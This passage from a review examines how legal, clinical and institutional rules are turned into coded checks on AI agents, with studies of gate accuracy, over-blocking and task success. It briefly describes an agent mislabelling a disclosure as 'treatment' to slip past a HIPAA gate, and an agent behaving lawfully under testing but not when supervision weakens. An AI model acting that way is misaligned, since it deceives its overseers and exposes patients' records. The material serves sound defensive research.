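exempt = provider(recipient) ∧ for_treatment(purpose)

limited = exempt ∨ minimum_necessary(content, purpose)

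The gate also has to apply the rule on psychotherapy notes, so it allows the disclosure only if

permitted ∧ limited ∧ (¬psychotherapy_notes(content) ∨ authorised(patient))

It can look up most of the facts:

| Predicate | Where the gate finds the answer | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| covered(sender) | The hospital's legal status | Yes, once at installation |
| provider(recipient) | Register of health care providers | Yes |
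| treats(recipient, patient) | Referral, appointment or care-team list | Usually |
| health_information(content) | The summary comes from the patient's chart | Yes |
| psychotherapy_notes(content) | The place where the document is stored | Usually, because HIPAA defines these as notes kept apart from the main record |
| for_treatment(purpose) | The stated purpose and any evidence for it | Not reliably |
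| minimum_necessary(content, purpose) | No database field | No, but the exemption may make it irrelevant |

Only the predicate for_treatment(purpose) still needs judgment. If it is true, the permission applies and nobody has to decide how much information is the minimum necessary. If it is false, the hospital needs a different permission, and someone may also have to judge how much information to send.

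An agent that labels a marketing disclosure "treatment" can therefore bypass both the permission requirement and the limit on content. The gate should check for evidence the agent did not create, such as an open referral to this cardiologist, and escalate if there is none. DeYoung and colleagues thought that a trained non-expert could verify most purposes with little effort. But even a genuine referral shows only that the cardiologist is treating the patient, and the agent might be sending this document for another reason.

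The encoding also involves an interpretation of the regulation. The formula requires the recipient to already be acting as this patient's provider, while the regulation refers only to the treatment activities of "a health care provider". A gate that applied the formula literally by checking the current care-team list could block a first referral to a new specialist.

The exemption covers disclosures to a provider and requests by a provider, but not the hospital's own use of the record. If the agent reads the entire chart to write a one-page summary, the minimum-necessary duty still applies to that reading, even though the later disclosure is exempt. So the hospital needs another check at the tool that retrieves the chart.

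### Why legal rules are hard to specify

The most familiar difficulty is open terms such as "minimum necessary" and "reasonable efforts". They have no fixed threshold, and a programmer who invents one is setting hospital policy, which may be stricter or looser than the law. The Nationality Act also gives officials discretion. One section lets the Secretary of State treat a limit of twelve months as six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues added a second rule that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend the limit, so the program can check for the decision, but an official must still make it.

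Some rules depend on what a person believes or intends. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a patient's death if the hospital suspects that a crime may have caused it. Without that condition, the clause would allow disclosures about any dead patient. A gate can look for a doctor's recorded suspicion, but lawyers would have to decide whether an agent's own inference could count as the hospital's suspicion. It can also be unclear what a stated purpose covers. DeYoung and colleagues could not tell from HIPAA whether a public health authority that receives data to control a disease may later use the data for something else.

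A rule in one statute can depend on another statute. Citizenship under one section of the Nationality Act depends on rights under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", so the program must include an old version of that Act. Other sections depend on what would have happened if a person had not died. Sergot and colleagues handled these by writing separate rules for the living and the dead, which they found extremely tedious.

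A faithful translation also preserves the statute's mistakes. GLBA restricts what a company may do with customer data it receives from a bank. If that company passes the data to a second company, the restriction on passing the data further does not apply to the second company, because it did not receive the data from a bank. DeYoung and colleagues considered this a loophole and wrote a formula that closes it. A hospital or bank may adopt the stricter formula as its own policy, but should not label it as the law.

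Laws from different jurisdictions can conflict. HIPAA generally overrides contrary state law but leaves stricter state privacy protections in force. The gate's rules for records that cross state borders must therefore reflect which state's law applies and whether it is stricter than HIPAA on the point at issue. A lawyer has to decide this, and the decision can then be encoded as a priority between rules.

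An amendment may change one definition that dozens of rules use. The gate must apply the new version from the day it takes effect and keep the old one, because an investigator will judge a past disclosure by the law in force when it was made. Language models can now help draft the testable rules, but someone still has to choose between possible meanings of the legal text and check every rule that the change affects.

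Finally, the system may lack the facts needed to apply a rule. For example, a patient may have signed a consent form on paper at another hospital. Garg and colleagues mark a condition as "unknown" when the log doesn't contain enough information to evaluate it, and check it again when more information arrives.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed that software provisionally assume that undecided conditions hold and leave them for a later audit, because delay could harm a patient. This default makes sense for a doctor who opens a chart in an emergency. It is a poor one for an agent that sends routine records outside the hospital, since an audit cannot undo the disclosure and waiting an hour for a person to decide will often do no harm.

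### Whether passing the check makes an action lawful

An action that passes the check meets the encoded rules, given the facts available to the gate. A court could still read the statute differently from the programmer, and a law that nobody encoded may also apply. DeYoung and colleagues' HIPAA encoding covers transmissions of information but leaves out broader requirements, such as developing standards for the security of records. A hospital can therefore violate one of those requirements even when a disclosure satisfies every encoded clause.

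A failed check doesn't prove that an action is unlawful, since the facts may be incomplete or a permission may depend on someone's judgment. A record of the result can help a hospital explain its decision, but the check cannot give the hospital legal immunity.

### Agents built to obey the law

An alternative is to have the agent itself read and obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws even when the people they work for tell them to. Legal duties currently fall on people, including those through whom companies and governments act. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents.

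O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already reason about ordinary legal text with some reliability, whereas much earlier scholarship imagined programmers coding a small, fixed set of legal rules in advance. A capable agent could find the relevant statute, notice an amendment and consult a lawyer in a hard case, so it might recognise a legal problem that a gate's rules don't cover.

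The other main argument in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is that liability after the event can be too weak. If a government AI agent breaks the law, immunity doctrines may protect both the officials and the state from claims. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want verification that agents will obey the law before they are given government power.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that an agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, but doubts that training can make an agent keep obeying the law. It might behave lawfully during testing and break the law when supervision weakens. A separate gate offers some protection because its verdict does not depend on the agent's motives.

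Other critics question whether law is the right target. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, one reader argued that if a law is a good idea in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. O'Keefe replied that he was proposing obedience only to a defined set of laws. That makes the proposal more practical, but someone has to choose the set, much as a hospital has to choose which rules to encode.

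For clinical agents, legal reasoning would help most with unforeseen cases and changes in statutes or regulations, but it would not supply a missing consent form. If the agent decides for itself that a disclosure is "for treatment", it is also judging its own request, which a separate check is meant to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues write about future agents as competent as human experts, so their article does not test whether any existing agent can do this reasoning safely.

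### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight, already requires a check on each action. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each call may look harmless in a test before deployment, but together the calls could steal the data and remove the originals. Sirkkavaara concludes that effective oversight of an agent requires a decision on every consequential action, with a recorded reason, a measure of uncertainty and a log that reveals tampering.

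Remy Wehrung objected in the comments that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He also warned that permanently supervising every action could make agents useless, and that an oversight tool nobody can inspect would just be another opaque system. Sirkkavaara replied that software can assess every action and send only a small fraction to people, as banks do to detect fraud. He added that outsiders need records of what the agent did to check the designer's claims about its permissions. By the end, both accepted that design and runtime controls complement each other.

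The text of the Act supports only part of Sirkkavaara's reading. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not require a verdict or a record for each action, although it does require two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. This suggests that the drafters spelled out case-by-case checks where they wanted them.

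Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, who develop a high-risk system or have it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it. Sirkkavaara describes this as a duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, but their duties fall under Article 26. They must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording relevant events automatically, but it doesn't specify an entry for every tool call. Records of individual actions would be useful evidence of oversight, and they may be the most practical kind for an agent that writes to health records, but the Act allows other methods. Sirkkavaara acknowledges that it prescribes no technical architecture.

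The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

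## Turning clinical guidance and institutional policy into testable rules

Clinical guidance is looser than a statute, which has an official text whose meaning a court can settle. A guideline recommends treatment for a typical patient with one disease, and a clinician may depart from it for good reason. Hospitals write their own policies for staff who already know how the hospital works, so they often leave out details a program would need.

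### Two formats for clinical rules

Programmers were encoding clinical rules long before AI agents existed. Arden Syntax, which dates from 1989 and is now an HL7 standard, stores each decision in a separate file called a medical logic module. The module lists the data to read, the event that triggers it, the test and the resulting action. In shortened form, the clinic's potassium rule could look like this:

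```
data:
  renewal := event {renewal request};
  potassium := read last ({serum potassium}
    where it occurred within the past 12 months);;
evoke: renewal;;
logic:
  if potassium > 5.0 then conclude true; endif;
  conclude false;;
action:
  write "Potassium above 5.0: doctor to review";;
```

The words in braces stand for queries to the local database. Each hospital has to write its own queries, so it cannot run another hospital's module unchanged. Developers call this the "curly braces problem".

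The module also mishandles missing data. In Arden Syntax, comparing a missing value with a number gives null, which is neither true nor false, and an `if` statement treats null like false. The module therefore sends no message for a patient with no recent potassium result, just as for a patient with a normal one. Hospitals mostly use these modules to alert clinicians, who may notice the missing result themselves. A gate that relied on this module would let the renewal through unless its author added a separate test for a missing result.

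Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a newer HL7 standard for decision support and for measuring the quality of care. A simplified version of the same rule is:

```
define "Latest potassium":
  Last([Observation: "Serum potassium"] O
    where O.effective during Interval[Now() - 12 months, Now()]
    sort by effective)

define "Potassium acceptable":
  "Latest potassium".value <= 5.0 'mmol/L'
```

Here "Serum potassium" refers to a shared list of laboratory codes, so two hospitals can use the same rule if both attach those codes to their results. If there is no result, "Potassium acceptable" is null. CQL only calculates values, and the surrounding software acts on them, so the clinic's gate could turn the null into a *return for revision*.

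Both formats make a rule precise once somebody has chosen the threshold and the time limit. They do not help with that choice, or with deciding which of several guidelines should apply.

### Guidelines that conflict in one patient

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied all the relevant guidelines together to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. She would have to take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, at five different times, and follow a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring.

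Some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline advised some patients with advanced nerve damage to avoid it. The patient's drugs included lisinopril for blood pressure and naproxen for joint pain. Naproxen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and together they can harm the kidneys and raise potassium. Most of the guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed did not discuss how to adapt their recommendations to older patients with several diseases.

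Those guidelines are two decades old, but the case still shows a problem with encoding guidelines one at a time. Each of the 12 prescriptions could pass a gate that checked only the guideline for the disease it treats. A gate that also checked interactions, like the clinic's, would escalate every lisinopril renewal while the patient took naproxen, even if her doctor had already considered and accepted the combination. The clinic could exempt interactions that a named clinician has reviewed, with an expiry date for each exemption and another review if her kidney function changes.

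A fixed order of priority works for many legal exceptions but is less suitable for conflicting clinical recommendations. For example, whether joint pain or blood pressure should come first depends on how severe each is and what the patient wants. Software can detect these conflicts, but a clinician and the patient have to resolve them.

### How many requirements code can enforce

A more basic problem with institutional policies is that they may contain nothing definite enough to test. Hong and colleagues looked for testable rules in 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. In 49, the agent received no security or safety rules. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together these make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven stated verifiable requirements, and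 five gave too little information to classify.

Without a stated rule, the expected behaviour can be inconsistent. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse in one task, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is qualified, but to answer an almost identical question in another. Hong and colleagues could find no single requirement that fitted both tasks.

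The review describes what researchers put into their tests, but hospitals may write more precise policies. Narrow tasks seem to make precision easier. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules that applied across tasks tested agents with a limited job, such as changing airline bookings, and a clinic's renewal agent has a similarly limited job.

In their second study, Hong and colleagues judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement in three policies. They first excluded sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil.

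| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical-record assistant | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

They considered six kinds of check. The examples here adapt theirs to a clinic.

| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation, a test of a tool call's arguments | The patient on the order must be the patient whose chart is open |
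| Schema constraint | The model's output must be a correctly formatted tool call or a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | No other tool may run until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Data about other patients must not reach the agent |
| User confirmation | A program, and not the model, asks the clinician to confirm an order |
| Response template | After an order, the user sees a fixed summary that the model did not write |

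API validation alone could enforce 81% of the enforceable airline requirements and 47% of the enforceable medical ones. Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which are harder to build, and all five came from the medical policy. A hospital could start with simple checks on arguments, though a record assistant will probably also need some of the more complex checks.

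### Requirements that resist code

Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements that code could not enforce into four groups.

- **Persona and style.** A medical assistant may have to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgments. No fixed test of a tool call can establish the tone of a conversation.
- **No invented information.** An agent that tells a patient about a test result that does not exist may not call any tool, so the gate never receives a proposed action.
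- **Following a procedure.** The airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Agent-C and similar systems can enforce the order of tool calls, but these are questions in a conversation.
- **Common sense.** Some requirements look definite but still need interpretation, like the airline rule about whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

An institution can sometimes change a requirement so that code can enforce it. For example, it could split the booking conversation between two agents, with the second starting only after the first has collected the customer's details. This takes more engineering than adding a check, and Hong and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between cost and the remaining risk. For requirements that code still can't enforce, an LLM checker may catch some violations, though such checkers make errors.

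### A medical policy that no hospital wrote

The medical result needs particular caution because language models wrote the policy. The benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests whether an agent can do tasks in an electronic medical record and came with no safety rules of its own. Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid favouring rules that suited their checks, so they automated the main steps:

1. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools.
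2. GPT-5 carried out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 205, and a language model merged these into 77.
4. They sampled 20 of the 77, split them into single requirements and removed duplicates, which left 38.

The 50 and the 38 make up the policy's 88 rules. Of these, 31 were out of scope, including rules the model had invented for tools the agent did not have.

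The 34 enforceable rules also include ten that nobody turned into code, because they needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. The benchmark already enforced one rule, and Hong and colleagues built checks for 23 more, so working checks covered 24 of the 57 requirements, or 42%. They call their overall figure of 74% a conservative lower bound, since better techniques might enforce more requirements. But that figure counts the ten medical rules as enforceable, which assumes that an expert could supply the missing facts.

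The study can't show whether medicine is harder to encode than airline service or the models wrote vaguer rules than a person would have. A hospital's real policy could score higher or lower.

### From written policy to Cedar rules, step by step

Writing checks by hand takes time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tests whether language models can do most of the writing, using the same 88-rule policy. Its pipeline translates the policy into Cedar, the policy language that denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches.

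1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the tools, arguments and data types that a rule may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for syntax errors, names that are not in the schema, rules that can never have any effect and rules that contradict each other. The model gets up to three attempts to correct what the software finds.
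4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting first as a judge and then as a verifier, compares the draft with the written policy.
5. The first model revises the rules in response to both sets of comments. The Cedar engine then applies the finished rules to each tool call, with no language model involved in the decision.

The third step always gives the same result on the same draft, but it checks the rules only against the schema and each other. Only the fourth step automatically checks the rules against the policy's meaning, and it relies on a language model's judgment.

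One of the policy's rules requires explicit confirmation before any change to the record. For prescriptions, the Cedar version amounts to:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  !(context has session &&
    context.session.pending_write_confirmed)
};
```

Cedar cannot read the conversation, so a separate program sets `pending_write_confirmed` when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message confirms them. If the host supplies no session data, the rule that requires this confirmation blocks the prescription. But several other `forbid` rules stop working without that data, including the one that limits a session to one patient.

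Much of a rule's meaning depends on that separate program. Another rule lets the agent prescribe only after the user has confirmed that the patient's allergies were reviewed. The program checks this by looking for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's earlier messages. A message saying that nobody has checked the allergies might also match, and this rule would then allow the prescription.

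Some of the rules tested were copied from code rather than translated from the policy. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy them from the checks that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand, to allow a comparison with those checks. Mondl and colleagues labelled each rule with its origin, so the two groups can be separated.

### What the block rates measure

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs through the rules. The runs used three versions of the tools: general web requests, a separate tool for each function, and the same tools with the hand-written checks added. The last column of this table is all blocked runs minus those that attempted a write.

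| Tools | Runs | Runs that tried to write | Of these, blocked | Runs blocked without a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 300 | 89 | 89 | 2 |
| Separate tools | 300 | 84 | 79 | 94 |
| Separate tools with hand-written checks | 300 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

They conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-written checks. The generated rules do address more topics, although four of the policy's eight sections, including those on clinical reasoning and on refusing misuse, have no Cedar rules. But a block rate cannot show that the blocks were right, because a single rule forbidding every write would have scored 100% in all three rows.

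The recorded tasks were ordinary, such as ordering a drug, and the users were not trying to break any rule. If nearly every attempted write broke the policy, either the agents were very careless or the rules blocked many legitimate writes. Mondl and colleagues did not measure false blocks, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations. They warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to turn protection off. In a further 149 runs, where users tried to provoke violations, the rules blocked all 99 that attempted a write. A high rate is easier to justify in those runs.

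The confirmation rule and the rule about restating the patient's identity each fired 416 times, more than any other rule, which gives some reason for suspicion. Both depend on the same `pending_write_confirmed` value, and a comment in the code describes the confirmation rule as a "universal-write-block". If the program that reads the conversation failed to recognise a valid confirmation, both rules would block a permitted write.

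Two other rules conflict. One, copied from the hand-written checks, forbids any order for a service, such as a referral, whose priority is anything other than "stat" (immediate). It fired 280 times. The other forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine referral can therefore pass both rules only if the agent leaves the priority field empty. The written policy supports the second rule but not the first. A search for rules that can never be satisfied together might miss this conflict, because an urgent order can still pass both.

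Mondl and colleagues state that runs without a write attempt cannot be blocked, but judging by their totals, the rules blocked 94 such runs with the separate tools. Some rules do apply to reading. One forbids requests for more than 50 records, and another forbids the next tool call after any tool has returned an error. If only a successful call clears the error, the agent could never recover, because this second rule would block every further call.

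### NOMOS: finding rules that cannot work

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) searched systematically for this kind of defect. Their compiler also uses a language model to draft rules, but the model can only choose from a fixed list of 34 predicates that people programmed beforehand for three areas of customer service. The model selects which predicate fits a sentence of the policy and which tools the rule should guard. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the choices that a majority of the drafts agree on.

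Ordinary code then looks for structural defects. In the retail policy, the model turned a requirement to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that look up a customer's identity. No conversation could have proceeded under that rule, so the compiler removed those two tools from it. The compiler also finds predicates that read an argument the tool does not have, and rules that require approval just to look something up.

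About 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test on a fixed set of drafts, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. The checks examine rules one at a time, so they can miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

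A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that banned sending the request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time staff should send it. The rule passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded runs from an agent with no gate and counting how often the rule would have blocked calls in successful runs. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

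Finally, they ran an agent built on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, with and without the compiled rules. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because the gate would find no violations of the rules it enforces.

| | Airline, without → with gate | Retail, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Writes carried out | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| Share of writes that broke a hand-written rule | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
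| The same, if one "yes" covers several announced writes | 36.8% → 2.6% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant, though on airline tasks the gate significantly improved the share that the agent completed in two, three or four repeated attempts. The third row shows how much the number of violations depends on how the policy is interpreted. The policy requires the customer to confirm a change, and under the looser reading of that sentence, nearly half of the original airline violations no longer count as violations.

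Even the separate, hand-written rules contained the same mistake as the gate. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights but allows those passengers to change cabin. One tool handles both kinds of change, and both sets of rules blocked it outright for basic economy. In the recorded airline runs, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals, including those of cabin upgrades that the policy permits. Yu and colleagues found the error only after a language model checked a sample of refusals against the full policy and they compared its objections with the records.

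The compiled rules also missed parts of the text. The model drafted rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

The gate can interfere with legitimate work much more elsewhere. In AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks through planted text from 46.5% to zero, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one of the other AgentDojo settings, task completion fell by as much as 76 percentage points. A rule that lets the agent write only to people the user has named works poorly for tasks where the agent has to find the recipient in a document. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves because the benchmark has none.

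### MANTRA: comparing two translations

A disagreement between two translations of the same text might reveal a mistake like the one about cabin upgrades. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses that idea to build tests for agents. It takes a written manual and a list of tools, and produces tasks with checks for whether an agent's trace followed the manual. The checks run afterwards, so MANTRA doesn't block anything while the agent works.

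For each task, GPT-5.4 writes the checks, such as a requirement to look at the inventory before ordering a monitor. It separately writes a model of the procedure, which states what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, then searches for two kinds of disagreement in traces of up to 16 steps:

- a trace that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the model, which suggests that a check is missing or that the model is too strict;
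- a trace that the model allows but that fails exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict or that the model is too loose.

A language model decides which side to repair, and Z3 searches again, for up to five rounds. A person can settle whatever remains. Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases from six manuals and kept 285, or 41%. They did not review the unresolved cases, some of which might have been usable. They kept the smallest share, 43 of 164 cases, from the longest manual, a guide to aircraft cabin safety with about 16,600 words. They kept 57 of 80 from the short airline policy.

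Agreement between the two translations is useful evidence, but the same model wrote both from the same text and could misread a sentence the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed the automatic comparison and found none in which both translations had invented the same content. They removed a few cases for other reasons, such as checks that required an exact string of text. They do not claim to formally certify compliance with the manual, and the search can miss inconsistencies that appear only after the sixteenth step.

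None of the six manuals comes from a hospital. The closest to a clinical manual is a fan wiki's guide to working as a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. A clinical manual with cross-references to drug lists and local protocols could produce more disagreements, and clinical staff would need to review them.

### Proof about code, evidence about meaning

Mathematical proof can verify part of the translation from policy to code. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a formal specification of the policy in Lean, a program that checks an agent's work against it, and a proof that the program and the specification always agree. Lean verifies the proof, so people don't have to trust the model that wrote it or read all the checking code, but they still have to review the specification.

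The proof covers every input the program could receive, including cases that no tester thought of. It doesn't show that the specification matches the written policy, because the policy is in ordinary language and Lean has no independent version of it to check the specification against. If the specification had wrongly barred basic economy passengers from ever using the airline's modification tool, Lean could still have proved that the code always enforced that rule. The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. Bhat and colleagues sometimes use a language model to extract those inputs from the agent's reasoning, and their guarantee doesn't cover extraction errors.

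The small model Qwen3-30B went from completing 32% of telecom tasks to completing 87% when it used verifiers generated from the policy. This is good evidence that the feedback helped on that benchmark. It does not validate the specification, because these figures measure task completion rather than compliance with every rule.

Checking that a testable rule keeps the intended meaning requires comparing it with the written rule and with the judgment of people who understand that rule. Replaying old runs, as Yu and colleagues did, can expose a rule that blocks nearly everything. Translating the written rule twice, independently, can expose an ambiguity. The calibration procedure proposed for ClinGuard would test clinical rules more directly by having clinicians who did not write them judge a sample of transactions. To measure false blocks, the sample also needs many randomly chosen actions that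 the policy permits.

If a gate allows all *n* permitted actions in a test, the hospital can be 95% confident that the gate's true false-block rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 permitted renewals, that limit is about 1%, provided that future renewals resemble the sample.

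## Controlled experiments on agents with and without checks

A check can apply its rules correctly and still make an agent worse at its job, for instance if the agent gives up after every refusal. Researchers test for this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the check. Experiments in simulations of customer service, car controls, medical records and radiology have had mixed results.

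### Coded checks on airline, in-car and medical-record tasks

Hong and colleagues wrote checks for three policies and tested the checks on working agents. They used 50 airline tasks, 100 tasks for an in-car voice assistant and 300 tasks in a simulated medical record. Language models had written the medical policy. In 50 further medical tasks, the simulated user tried to provoke a violation. The agent always had the full policy in its instructions. In the runs without checks, the checking code still recorded violations but did not block them.

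| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| Medical records with a provoking user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

Switching on the checks necessarily reduced violations to zero in every row, because the checks also define what counts as a violation. The in-car benchmark's own policy score, which covers the whole policy and relies partly on a language model's judgment, is better evidence that the agent's behaviour improved. It rose from 83% to 97%.

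The rise in completed tasks was statistically significant for the in-car and medical tasks but not for the airline tasks. The medical result also depends on which unchecked agent is used for comparison. An agent that made general web requests, instead of using a separate tool for each function, completed 64% of tasks without checks, which is not significantly lower than the 67% completed with checks. However, the general requests led to violations in 39% of runs, so narrower tools may have prevented some violations even without checks.

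Blocking may not be the only reason for the gains. In the runs with checks, six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools required extra arguments, such as the ID of the customer who owns a ticket. Having to supply the ID might make an agent look up a fact it would otherwise have skipped. The extra arguments also affect the violation counts, because the researchers counted a run as a violation if the agent could not supply an extra argument when they replayed a call, even though the original call may have been permissible.

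### Gates that raised success in a simulated airline

In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, four coded gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The agent, GPT-4o mini, attempted each of 50 tasks five times. A repeat with 15 new attempts at each of the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Reddy and colleagues did not separately test the gates on unseen tasks, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

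Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts at 26% of tasks with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, so they treat the gain as only suggestive.

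They also tested gates where they expected little benefit, in a simulated shop whose tools already reject forbidden requests. The success rate on eight tasks was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A programming mistake in the gates explains much of the drop, because it blocked corrected requests that the shop's tools would have accepted.

On eight airline tasks chosen because they often produced the targeted violations, the gates raised success by 30 points, more than twice the gain on the full set. A vendor who demonstrated a gate only on such tasks could make it look far more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

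Reddy and colleagues measured block precision by counting a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not contain the blocked call. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Block precision | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before writing to it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
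| Baggage change must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The five gates together made 320 blocks, of which 257 (80%) were correct. This figure may overstate their accuracy, because blocking a call that the policy permits but the task does not need would also count as correct.

Only the cancellation gate helped the agent finish more tasks. Success was 4 points higher without the passenger gate, even though all nine of that gate's blocks were correct. Chance could explain the difference, but a correct block can also leave the agent stuck. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. An airline might still keep the passenger gate because preventing forbidden changes has value even when the task then fails.

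### A small language model as its own checker

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM checker instead of coded rules. The study used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the older version of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. In the simplest setup, the model called tools directly. In the setup with the most checking, the same model wrote a plan, proposed an action, and then compared that action with the policy. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposed action anyway.

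| Model and tasks | Task success, without → with checker | Success with no violation, without → with checker | Text processed with checker, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0% → 0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0% → 0.6% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 |

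The checks mainly increased the computing required and hardly changed task success, despite the "tax" in the paper's title. The largest fall, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, was smaller than the uncertainty in the two success rates.

The checker also did little to help agents complete tasks without a violation. Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke the policy with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. They conclude that the models can recognise a violation but rarely find a permitted way to finish the task.

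Part of the low score may come from a mismatch between the checker and the scoring. A separate audit program counted any use of an identifier that the agent had not obtained from the system's records as a violation. It found such violations in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so at most 6.3% of those runs could count as free of violations. Many of the flagged calls were customer lookups, but the checker's published instructions required it to approve every lookup, so it was unlikely to prevent those violations.

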